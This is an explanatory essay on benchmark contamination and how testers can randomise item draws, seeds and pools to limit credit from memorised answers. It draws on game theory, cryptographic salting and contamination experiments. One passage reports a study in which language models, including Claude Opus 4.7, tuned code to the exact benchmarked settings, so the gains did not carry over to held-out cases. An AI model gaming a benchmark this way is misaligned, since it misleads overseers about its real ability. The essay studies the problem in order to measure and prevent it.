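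The last row matches the largest of the 93 open-weight models that Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used to relate factual knowledge to size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Li found that total parameters predicted their factual knowledge better than active ones did. A trillion items is not necessarily too many for the largest models to store, since all of them would fit if answers took 5 bits instead of 10.

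These figures extrapolate far beyond the measurements, from 20 million parameters to 8 billion (a factor of 400) and to 1.6 trillion (a factor of 80,000). A useful model also needs most of its capacity for language, facts and skills. The calculation assumes that the answers have no pattern, unlike those to the baker problem.

For the largest models, training data would probably run out before memory did. At 50 tokens an item, showing a model 10¹² items once would take 50 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

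Seeing an answer once is seldom enough to memorise it, either, and short answers are much easier to memorise than long ones. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the data for an ordinary training task and measured how much of each code the adapter kept. It kept an average of 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared 12 times. For an eight-digit number that appeared 12 times, it kept 18.9 of 26.4 bits. If the shortfall is 7.5 bits for every number, an answer sampled from the model has about one chance in 180 of being right, so such answers would score almost nothing on average under exact matching.

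The kind of training also matters. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on the same task with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers the model itself produces. The adapter stored none of the codes, because the model rarely or never produced a correct one that could be rewarded.

A model with room for a lookup table may not build one. Song and Ye trained small models on division modulo a prime number. Some had an estimated capacity well above what the training answers required, yet they learned the general rule without first memorising the examples. So capacity sets an upper limit on coverage, but actual coverage also depends on how often each item appears in training and whether there is something easier to learn.

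### Six premises

The mapping predicts that a model with stored answers will lose its unearned points when the tester draws fresh items at random. If the draw is even over N items and the model has room for B answers, the unearned part can't exceed (B/N)(1 − a). The prediction needs six premises:

1. The two sides' interests are opposed.
2. The draw is unknown while the model is in training.
3. The store is bounded, which fails if the model can look answers up during the test.
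4. A stored answer doesn't help with any other item, which fails if the model learns a method from near-copies.
5. Random items measure the same thing as the fixed ones, and are no easier or harder.
6. Each side makes only one move.

### When nobody means to cheat

Some developers work against the tester. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's results for Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and promised only verbally not to train on it. But much contamination is accidental, and a developer who wants to know how good its own model is shares the tester's interest.

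In a middle case, nobody intends to game the test but someone keeps whatever scores best. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models write programs for graphics chips. In each round a model proposed a revision, and the procedure kept it only if it ran faster on a set of measured configurations. Of 53 programs that beat their starting point on those configurations, 16 failed to do so on a held-out one. Claude Opus 4.7 once wrote a fast path for the case the benchmark measured. The resulting program was eight times as fast as the original on that case but 10% slower on the held-out configuration.

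No one had told the models to exploit the test. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to code tuned for the exact settings measured and two to hardware limits that left no room for improvement, so not every failure was gaming. The experiment concerns programs under revision, not training data, but a developer who tries several training mixtures and keeps the one with the best benchmark score applies the same kind of selection. Near-copies of test items could then accumulate in the training data without anyone deciding to add them.

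The predicted upper limit on coverage holds even if the developer isn't an opponent. If a model has stored the answers to 5,000 of a million equally likely items, its coverage is 0.5%, whether an opponent chose those items or a web crawler happened to pick them up.

The claim that good testers must randomise is harder to defend, because Orton's second theorem depends on a preparer who would exploit any predictable opponent. Without such a preparer, a fixed list of test items can work as well as a random draw, provided the list stays out of the training data. A cooperative developer can even search its data for the test items and report what it finds, help that a chess player would not give an opponent.

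### Tasks with many moves

The sixth premise fits a question with a short answer, but many evaluations now test agents. An agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands or querying a database, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) writes the probability of a complete run as a product over its steps, where each step contributes the probability of the agent's action multiplied by the probability of the environment's response. The environment's responses correspond to the opponent's moves in Orton's game.

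If the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, its entropy is zero, and one stored sequence of actions solves the task every time. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses this in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. It returns an agent to an earlier point by resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions. According to the paper, the method needs deterministic responses and an external state that can be reset.

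Random responses make replay much less useful. Suppose every step has two equally likely responses, each requiring a different next action. Over 20 steps this gives about a million possible sequences, and a single stored run fits only one of them. But as in chess, the model needs preparation only up to the handover position. If the difficult part is over after three responses, there are only eight sequences to prepare for, and the randomness in the remaining 17 steps doesn't protect against memorised answers. A tester who wants to vary an agent task should therefore put the variation before the difficult part.

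Some evidence suggests that stored runs help less on longer tasks. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) placed records of past successful runs in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Accuracy rose from 19% to 78% with 64 records on database tasks, which take few steps, but only from 43% to 50% on operating-system tasks, which take more. But longer records also take up more of the prompt, and *LifelongAgentBench* gives excessive input length as one reason that adding more records stopped helping. The records also weren't stored answers in the sense of the mapping, because they were in the prompt and not in the model's weights.

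In some agent tasks, only one move counts. If the tester checks only a finished product, such as a corrected program, a model that has stored the correction can submit it however the environment responds. Randomising those responses then protects the test only if it changes which correction is right.

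## How much randomness an evaluator needs, and when to draw it

Random items limit what a model can gain from stored answers, but the number of items a tester needs depends on when the tester draws them. A few hundred are enough if the tester draws them after training. If the developer can see the items before training, the number needed grows with the model's memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the known guarantee requires about a trillion items.

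### Items drawn after training

A frozen model is one whose training has ended, so nothing drawn later can affect its weights. Suppose a generator can produce a trillion items, and a frozen model would get a share μ of them right. The tester draws n items independently and records the share the model gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far this share is likely to be from μ. The probability that it is off by ε or more is at most

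2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the risk the tester will accept, gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The tester needs 185 items for a margin of 10 points, 738 for 5 points and 18,445 for 1 point. These estimates are conservative. The usual bell-curve approximation gives 97 items for a margin of 10 points, but Hoeffding's inequality holds without approximation for any model and any number of items.

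The model's memory does not appear in the formula because the items are drawn too late for the developer to prepare the model for them. But the test measures μ, which includes any credit for stored answers. The model in the earlier example, which had stored 300 of a benchmark's 500 answers, would still score about 0.78 on items drawn from that benchmark, however late the draw. The generator therefore still has to be large enough to keep coverage low.

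One draw can serve several models if all of them are frozen first. For m models the formula becomes ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²), so testing 100 models to within 10 points takes 415 items, a little over twice as many as testing one. Reusing the items on models trained later is riskier, because earlier scores may have influenced how developers built those models.

Some software competitions already draw their problems after entrants submit their final programs. SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true), takes its formulas from a public library. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), a program picks the formulas using a seed, a number that determines all its random choices. The organisers compute the seed by adding numbers supplied by the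 entrants to the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index. In another year, SMT-COMP froze its library on 31 May, took final versions of the solvers until 27 June and read the index on 30 June.

Winterer and colleagues say the purpose is to prevent the organisers from manipulating the seed, but the timing also prevents entrants from preparing for the selection. How much this helps depends on the size of the library. The competition uses 1,400 formulas from a class of 10,000 but every formula from a class of 300 or fewer, so the draw adds no uncertainty for the small classes. The organisers also scramble the formulas slightly so that solvers can't recognise them by surface features.

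The organisers of CASC, a competition for theorem-proving programs, draw problems late and include new ones. According to *The CADE ATP System Competition*, they pick the problems at random from a library and release that version of the library only after the competition has started, so entrants have not seen the newest problems.

### A pool published before training

If the tester publishes the items before training, the developer can choose a model to suit them, so a guarantee has to hold for every model that training could produce. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young prove a result about games that provides such a guarantee.

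Take a zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which the opponent has c pure strategies. A player's best mixed strategy may involve an enormous number of moves. Lipton and Young show that the player can do almost as well by choosing evenly from a list of slightly more than

ln(c) / (2ε²)

moves, which may include repeats. Even if the opponent knows the list, the player's result is at most ε worse than the value of the game.

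In a test, the tester's moves are items and the developer's pure strategies are the models it could submit. The developer's payoff is 1 if the model gets the item right and 0 otherwise. Let V be the value, the highest score any of the c models can be sure of when the tester mixes over all possible items in the best way. The proof shows that some list holds every model below V + ε:

1. Draw k items at random from the tester's best mixed strategy.
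2. Pick any one of the c models. Its expected score on each item is at most V, so by Hoeffding's inequality its average on the k items reaches V + ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²).
3. If k is greater than ln(c) / (2ε²), that probability is below 1/c.
4. Adding up over all c models, the expected number that reach V + ε is below 1. Since the actual number is always whole, it must be zero for at least one list.

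The list grows slowly with the number of models. With ε = 0.1, it needs 346 items for a thousand models and 691 for a million.

The proof doesn't identify a good list, but if the tester draws another ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) items, a random list works with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 150 extra items. The same argument works if the tester draws evenly from a generator instead of using the best mixed strategy. The guarantee is then that no model's score on the list exceeds its score across the whole generator by ε or more.

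A model with S bits of memory is one of at most 2^S possible models, so ln(c) is at most 0.693 × S. At ε = 0.1, the list needs about 35 items per bit of memory. By the estimate of Morris and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 29 billion bits, which would require about 10¹² items. Counting every possible setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters would raise S to 128 billion bits and the list to 4.4 × 10¹² items.

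A list of this length is sufficient, but a shorter one may be enough. The proof allows for a developer who finds the best of all 2^S models for the list, which no real training process does. The length needed also depends on how many bits each answer takes. At 10 bits per answer, the 8-billion-parameter model could store the answers to only 10% of a list of 29 billion items. That list is 35 times shorter than the bound, but it would keep the gain to 10 points against a model that only stores answers.

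For true-or-false questions with no pattern in the answers, the bound is nearly exact. Guessing scores 50%, and the table shows how many items per bit of memory a model could cover and still score 60%.

| Method | Items per bit of memory |
|---|---|
| Store one answer in every five and guess the rest | 5 |
| Store the more common answer in each group of 15 and give it for all 15 | 15 |
| The best possible method, according to information theory | 34 |
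| Lipton and Young's bound | 35 |

The second method is more efficient because it only has to be right slightly more than half the time. Ordinary training probably doesn't find anything close to the best possible method, but a guarantee that holds against every model has to cover one that uses it.

A list that is long enough for one model can be too short for a larger one. Lipton and Young apply their result to circuits (networks of logic gates) that answer yes-or-no questions about strings of n bits. If circuits with s-bit descriptions are far too small to answer every question correctly, there is a list of 9s strings on which each of them gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. But for any list of that length, some circuit roughly n times larger gets every answer on it right.

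### Salting

Cryptographers use randomness against precomputation in a different way. Instead of storing passwords, a website can store their hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to reverse. An attacker can compute the hashes of millions of common passwords in advance and save them in a table. To prevent this, the website adds a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. The attacker would then need a separate table for every possible salt.

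Dong, Liu and Wu (2024), in *Tight Characterizations for Preprocessing against Cryptographic Salting*, calculate how well this works. Their attacker stores S bits of advice before learning the salt, and can then query the function T times. Let ε(T) be the best possible chance of success with T queries and no advice. If the salt is equally likely to be any of K values, the attacker's chance of success is at most

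2ε(T) + 2S/K

In the terms of a test, ε(T) corresponds to ability and S/K to coverage, counting one stored bit per problem. The proof turns an attacker with advice into one without it:

1. Suppose the attacker succeeds with probability p on a random salt. On L independently drawn salts, it succeeds every time with probability at least p^L.
2. Replace the advice with S random bits. They match the real advice with probability 2^(−S), so the attacker still succeeds on all L salts with probability at least 2^(−S) × p^L.
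3. An attacker without real advice succeeds on all L salts with probability at most (ε(T) + L/K)^L, where L/K allows for salts that come up more than once.
4. Combining these gives p ≤ 2^(S/L) × (ε(T) + L/K), and choosing L = S gives the bound.

In 2018 Coretti and colleagues proved a weaker bound of about ε(T) + ST/K, leaving out smaller factors. With 29 billion bits of advice, 10¹² salts and 1,000 queries, ST/K is 29, which is too large to limit a probability. The corresponding term in the newer bound, 2S/K, has no factor of T and is 0.058. If the problem is so hard that ε(T) is 1%, the newer bound shows that advice can raise the chance of success to at most 7.8%.

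The newer bound is close to the best possible for some problems. For example, an attacker trying to find two inputs with the same hash can store answers for about S salts and work normally on the others. This succeeds with probability about ε(T) + S/K.

At the abilities typical of AI tests, doubling ε(T) makes the bound too loose. For an ability of 0.45 and the same S and K, the bound on the score is 0.96. Dong and colleagues give a second version, ε(T) + 4√(S/K), but it exceeds 1 here. The formula in step 4 gives a tighter bound of 0.67 when L is about 106 billion. The second version guarantees a gain of at most 10 points only if K is at least 1,600 times S.

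The next table compares the three situations for a margin of 10 points, with 95% confidence in the first row. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and could hold 252 billion bits.

| Situation | What the tester needs | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items drawn after training | Items in the draw | 185 | 185 |
| Pool published before training | Items in the pool | 1.0 × 10¹² | 8.7 × 10¹² |
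| Salt drawn after training | Possible salts, each giving an independent problem | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ |

With an even draw, the guarantees in the first two rows are relative to the model's score across the whole generator, which may already include credit for stored answers. The salting bound is instead relative to what the model could do with no stored advice.

That stronger guarantee depends on the problems being independent. In the definition Dong and colleagues use, each of the K salts selects a separately drawn copy of the problem, so knowing the answer for one salt doesn't help with any other. Cryptographers design hash functions to behave roughly this way, but most test templates don't have this property. A 64-bit salt has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, enough to make the term 4√(S/K) negligible, but the baker template would still produce only one kind of problem with it.

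If the problems are independent, asking one of many possible questions about each makes stored answers even less useful, because an answer has to match both the salt and the question. Dong and colleagues report a bound of about T/N + ST/(KN) for finding an input that a random function maps to a given output, where N is the number of possible outputs.

### Short seeds

Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, point out that mixing over m strategies takes at least log₂ m random bits. Drawing one test item from a trillion therefore takes 40 bits, and drawing 185 items independently takes about 7,400. In practice, testers usually use a program to expand a much shorter random seed into a long sequence of pseudorandom numbers.

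Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, study what a player loses by having too few random bits. Over n rounds of matching pennies, the hider needs n random bits to be completely unpredictable. Suppose the hider has only 60 bits for 100 rounds, and the matcher knows the program that turns those bits into moves. A matcher with unlimited computing power can list all 2⁶⁰ seeds and work out the moves each one would produce. In every round, the matcher crosses off the seeds that don't fit the moves so far, then plays the move that most of the remaining seeds would produce next.

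This strategy wins at least 40 pennies on average over the 100 rounds. If the remaining seeds split evenly, the matcher expects to win nothing that round but can cross off half of them, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If they all agree, the matcher wins a penny but learns nothing. If three quarters agree, the matcher expects to win half a penny and remove 0.81 bits. In every case the expected winnings plus the bits removed come to at least 1, so the total over 100 rounds is at least 100. Since there are only 60 bits to remove, at least 40 must be winnings.

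Checking 2⁶⁰ seeds is a huge computation, and each additional bit doubles it. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players whose computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. For these players, a seed much shorter than n is enough for nearly perfect play if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, because recovering the primes from the product is much harder. The secure generators mentioned earlier exist only if one-way functions do. The theorem applies as n becomes large, so a tester can't use it to decide how long a particular seed should be.

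Hubáček and colleagues extend the negative half of this result to all repeated zero-sum games except those where some pure strategy is always at least as good as the alternatives. If one-way functions don't exist, a fast opponent can learn a short seed from past moves and use it to predict later ones. The advantage they prove for this opponent is smaller than in the unlimited case, and may shrink as the game gets longer. They leave open whether a fast opponent could always do better.

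A tester who generates a new batch of items each month from a single seed is playing a repeated game of this kind, because developers can study the old batches to predict the next. A long seed and a cryptographic program should prevent such predictions, provided one-way functions exist. Budinich and Fortnow also show, under a further assumption, that a very short seed can be enough if the player using it can compute for longer than the opponent. This is unlikely to help a tester, who usually has much less computing power than the developer.

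For a single test of a frozen model, a tester can save random bits without relying on one-way functions. Kalyanaraman and Umans reuse a small amount of randomness over many rounds by making draws that are almost independent in pairs but not all together. In a simple version for tests, the tester numbers the items from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime close to a trillion, and chooses two numbers a and b at random from that range. The tester then uses items a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and so on, subtracting multiples of p from any number above p − 1.

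Any two of these items are independent, which is enough for Chebyshev's inequality. It is weaker than Hoeffding's and requires 1/(4ε²δ) items. For a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, the tester needs 500 items instead of 185, but only 80 random bits instead of 7,400. The saving depends on the model being frozen, because anyone who sees the first two items can calculate a and b and predict the rest. The tester should therefore use each pair (a, b) only once.

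Some repeated games need hardly any randomness because both players gain by cooperating. In an example from Hubáček and colleagues, each player gets 3 points per round when both cooperate. A player who breaks the agreement gains at most 3 extra points, then loses at least that much because the other player punishes them for the rest of the game. Both players therefore cooperate until the last round, when each tosses a coin.

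Tests can work in a similar way if developers expect to take part again and the tester can penalise cheating. The theorem-proving competition takes its problems from the TPTP library, which also published older competition rules that prohibit entrants from precomputing and storing information about those problems. But penalties work only if the organisers can detect violations, and stored answers are much harder to find in a model's weights than in ordinary program code.

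### Keeping the seed secret

Developers can know the generator and the program that chooses the items, but they must not be able to learn or predict the seed until the model is frozen.

A secret seed can still be too short. A 16-bit seed has 65,536 possible values. If each produces a test of 185 items, at most about 12 million different items can ever appear, even if the generator could produce a trillion. A developer who had the generator could train on all of them. Storing the answers at 10 bits each would take 121 million bits, less than half a percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold. A 64-bit seed avoids this problem because it has far more possible values than the generator has items.

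A seed can also be easy to guess. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) describes how a solver competition chose its problems that year, using the number 2026 as the seed. An entrant who guessed the seed and had the selection program and the list of problems before the deadline could have worked out which problems would be chosen. CRIL does not report that anyone did so.

SMT-COMP's seed is much harder to predict. An entrant who knew all the other entrants' numbers would still have to predict the stock index, which the organisers multiply by 100 before adding it. If the index were near 20,000 and the entrant could predict it to within 1%, about 40,000 seeds would remain possible. With that many seeds, almost any formula in the larger classes could come up, so the entrant would have to prepare for nearly the whole library. The competition uses an ordinary random-number function, not a cryptographic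 one, but this matters little because the solvers are final before anyone can compute the seed.

If testers choose the seed, it might leak, or they might try several seeds and keep one that favours a particular model. Using a public number that nobody knows until after the deadline prevents both. Alternatively, testers can choose a long random seed early, publish its hash and reveal the seed after the test, so anyone can check that it never changed. This prevents testers from switching seeds after seeing the models, but doesn't prevent a leak.

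The developer also has to show that the model is frozen, for example by giving the tester a copy or publishing a hash of the weights. If the model can search the web during the test, the seed has to stay secret until the test is over. Once the tester reveals the seed, the 185 items are effectively public, so any model trained after that has to be tested on a new draw.

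## Scores on leaked items and on freshly drawn ones

A model that has stored some of a test's answers should score above its ability on that test and at its ability on new items. Experiments in which researchers deliberately add test items to training data agree well with this prediction. Results from published benchmarks are harder to interpret, because scores on new items can be lower for reasons unrelated to memory.

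### Test items added to training data on purpose

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its solutions. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored about the same as models trained on none. At about 100 copies, scores jumped nearly to the maximum.

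The researchers then made two altered versions of the problems, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers, and therefore the answers, changed. Scores on both versions fell to between 0% and 0.04%, however many copies the model had seen.

In the score formula c + (1 − c)a, these models' ability, a, was almost zero, so their score was almost equal to their coverage, c. Coverage was still low at 10 copies, even though the entire test had leaked, so the share of a benchmark that has leaked can be a poor guide to how many answers a model has stored. The experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have learned a method from the leaked solutions, because models this small can hardly solve competition problems.

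A hundred copies of the test set is heavy contamination. The largest model had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies would make up 2% of that. The models also had to generate a whole solution, and one wrong token can spoil the rest. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, scores after training on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40.

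Models seem to need fewer copies when they are larger or the answers are shorter. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used two models with 8 billion parameters, both trained on the same 500 billion tokens. One model's training data also included test items from five benchmarks, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. The researchers then simulated 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked, and compared the scores with the clean model's. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects.

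| Which items leaked | Copies of each | Error of the raw score | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random ones | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random ones | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| The easiest | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium ones | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| The hardest | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

These results closely fit the formula for the unearned gain, c(1 − a). If the model memorises every leaked item, c is 0.3. On the hardest items a is close to zero, so the gain should be almost 30 points, and it was 29.2. On the easiest items a is close to 1, so the gain should almost vanish, and it did. For random items, a gain of 13.1 points implies an ability of 56%. At that ability, the smaller gain at 16 copies suggests that the model had memorised about half of the leaked items.

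The last column shows scores corrected by a technique that Wei and colleagues call spiking. The developer plants randomly chosen test items in the training data and records how many copies of each went in. After training, the developer measures how well the model predicts the text of the planted items, compared with items deliberately left out, and uses the comparison to estimate how likely each other item is to have leaked. The correction keeps the model's actual results on items that are probably clean. For items that probably leaked, it replaces the result with an estimate of whether the model would have got them right without the leak, based on how confidently a different model answers them.

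Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the detector, but it did little better than guessing on items that had leaked only once. The correction also made the score worse when the easiest items had leaked, because there was almost nothing to correct. Only the developer can plant items. Wei and colleagues also limited their tests to exact copies.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested more directly whether stored answers help with other items of the same kind. In each of 2,048 tasks, the model completes a database query or a short Python function by choosing one of four values. Each task has a unique key, and a private list gives the correct value for each key. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

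Singh trained pairs of LoRA adapters for two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The two adapters in each pair were trained on the answers to different sets of 512 tasks of the same form, with each answer repeated 64 times. The adapters scored between 28.1% and 35.7% on tasks whose answers they had been trained on, and between 24.7% and 25.0% on the other tasks, so learning 512 answers did not help with the other tasks.

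By the score formula, the gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points correspond to a coverage of only 4% to 14%. The gains depend on the set-up, including how strongly Singh applied the adapters, so they don't show how much contamination inflates the scores of commercial models.

The gains remained when Singh rephrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when he renamed the tables and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points), but rewording eliminated the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because Singh's altered tasks kept the original key, which was enough for the model to find the stored answer, while Schaeffer's small models had memorised each solution as the continuation of one exact text. Rewording a leaked item may not make the stored answer useless, so changing the answer is safer.

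### Leaked answers in a programming benchmark

Most leading AI developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to report progress. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

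OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaked answers. For every task, GPT-5 prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorised details. Each model reproduced the original fix for at least one task, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed them.

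OpenAI had first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

Tasks like this are defective whether or not they leak. OpenAI separately examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make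 up 16% of the benchmark.

Leaked answers help a model more on flawed tasks, because it has almost no chance of passing them by skill alone and a memorised fix adds nearly a full point per task. If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving little room below that limit for meaningful progress.

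The audit doesn't show how much of any model's score came from stored fixes. Measuring that would require comparing the scores with those on new tasks of the same difficulty, or with those of a model that had never seen the old tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, so it stopped reporting them and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The same search had found fewer leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from it.

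OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable.

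By the engineers' count, only 482 of the 731 tasks are sound. A model that passes 80.3% passes 587, so at least 105 of its passes are on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, but this was the flaw the engineers named most often for only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The other passes could come from good guesses about what the hidden tests require, or from knowledge of the projects' later code. The engineers were looking for broken tasks rather than leaks, so their audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

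### New versions of old benchmarks

The most direct way to look for stored answers is to write new items that resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from any language model.

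The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing. Even the models that lost points could solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

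Zhang and colleagues took unusual care to make the two sets equally hard:

- They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.
- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

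Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains part of the drop but not all of it.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a generator instead. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and drew 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. This gave 50 tests of 100 questions, which they ran on 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

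Stored answers would produce that pattern, since changing the numbers in a problem usually changes its answer, while changing the names does not. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also concluded more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The evidence for this broader conclusion was weak even in 2024, and the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest model they discuss in this context.

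Later work has compared items from before and after a model's release. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen2.5, a family of open models with high scores in mathematics. The researchers gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and let it continue. On MATH-500, a selection from MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

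On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the same Qwen model completed none of the problems and gave the right answer to 2%. It completed 6 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME exam and none of the 30 from 2025. Without the rest of the question, a model has little chance of finding the answer unless it has stored the question or the answer. The 53.6% is only a rough measure of coverage, because the model may have recalled some questions and then worked out their answers.

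Wu and colleagues used this result to explain a puzzling finding about reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded answers more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when its answers were rewarded at random, while Llama did not improve in the same way. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that any training brought out its skills, or the training was helping it retrieve answers it had already memorised.

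Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations by building a generator of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, so that the items could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards improved Qwen's results on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. This supports the explanation that the original gain came from stored answers, but long calculations with decimal answers are quite different from competition problems, and random rewards might bring out habits that help only with competition problems. Neither explanation accounts for the whole gain, because much of it came from Qwen getting used to the standard chat format, which had lowered its initial score.

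### Other reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on new items only because they are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues made some of their variants harder on purpose, and scores fell as they added conditions to a question. The largest drops, of up to 65 points, came from adding a detail that looks relevant but isn't. One question asks how many kiwis someone picked and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Some models did no better with eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, so the lack of a stored solution can't have been the only cause.

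Difficulty can also change without anyone intending it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains groups of four simple questions that test the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture. In one group, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same question. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three combined. Reviewers had checked that all four required the same reasoning.

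Sampling noise is another possible cause. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and GSM1k has 1,205, so for a model that gets 80% right on both, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.6 points. Chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8.

Noise matters much more for GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 tests of only 100 questions each. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on a test has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of its 50 scores will differ by about 18 points on average. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much easier than others. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that one model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and another's by about 15. Even allowing for varied difficulty, gaps of that size are not evidence of anything beyond occasional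 mistakes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original 100 questions than on a typical draw. This would be very unlikely if the 25 results were independent, but all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the average draw, nearly every model would have done better on them. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study in why evaluations need basic statistical tests. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reanalyses 20 open models while allowing for differences between questions, and concludes that many of the drops are statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset.

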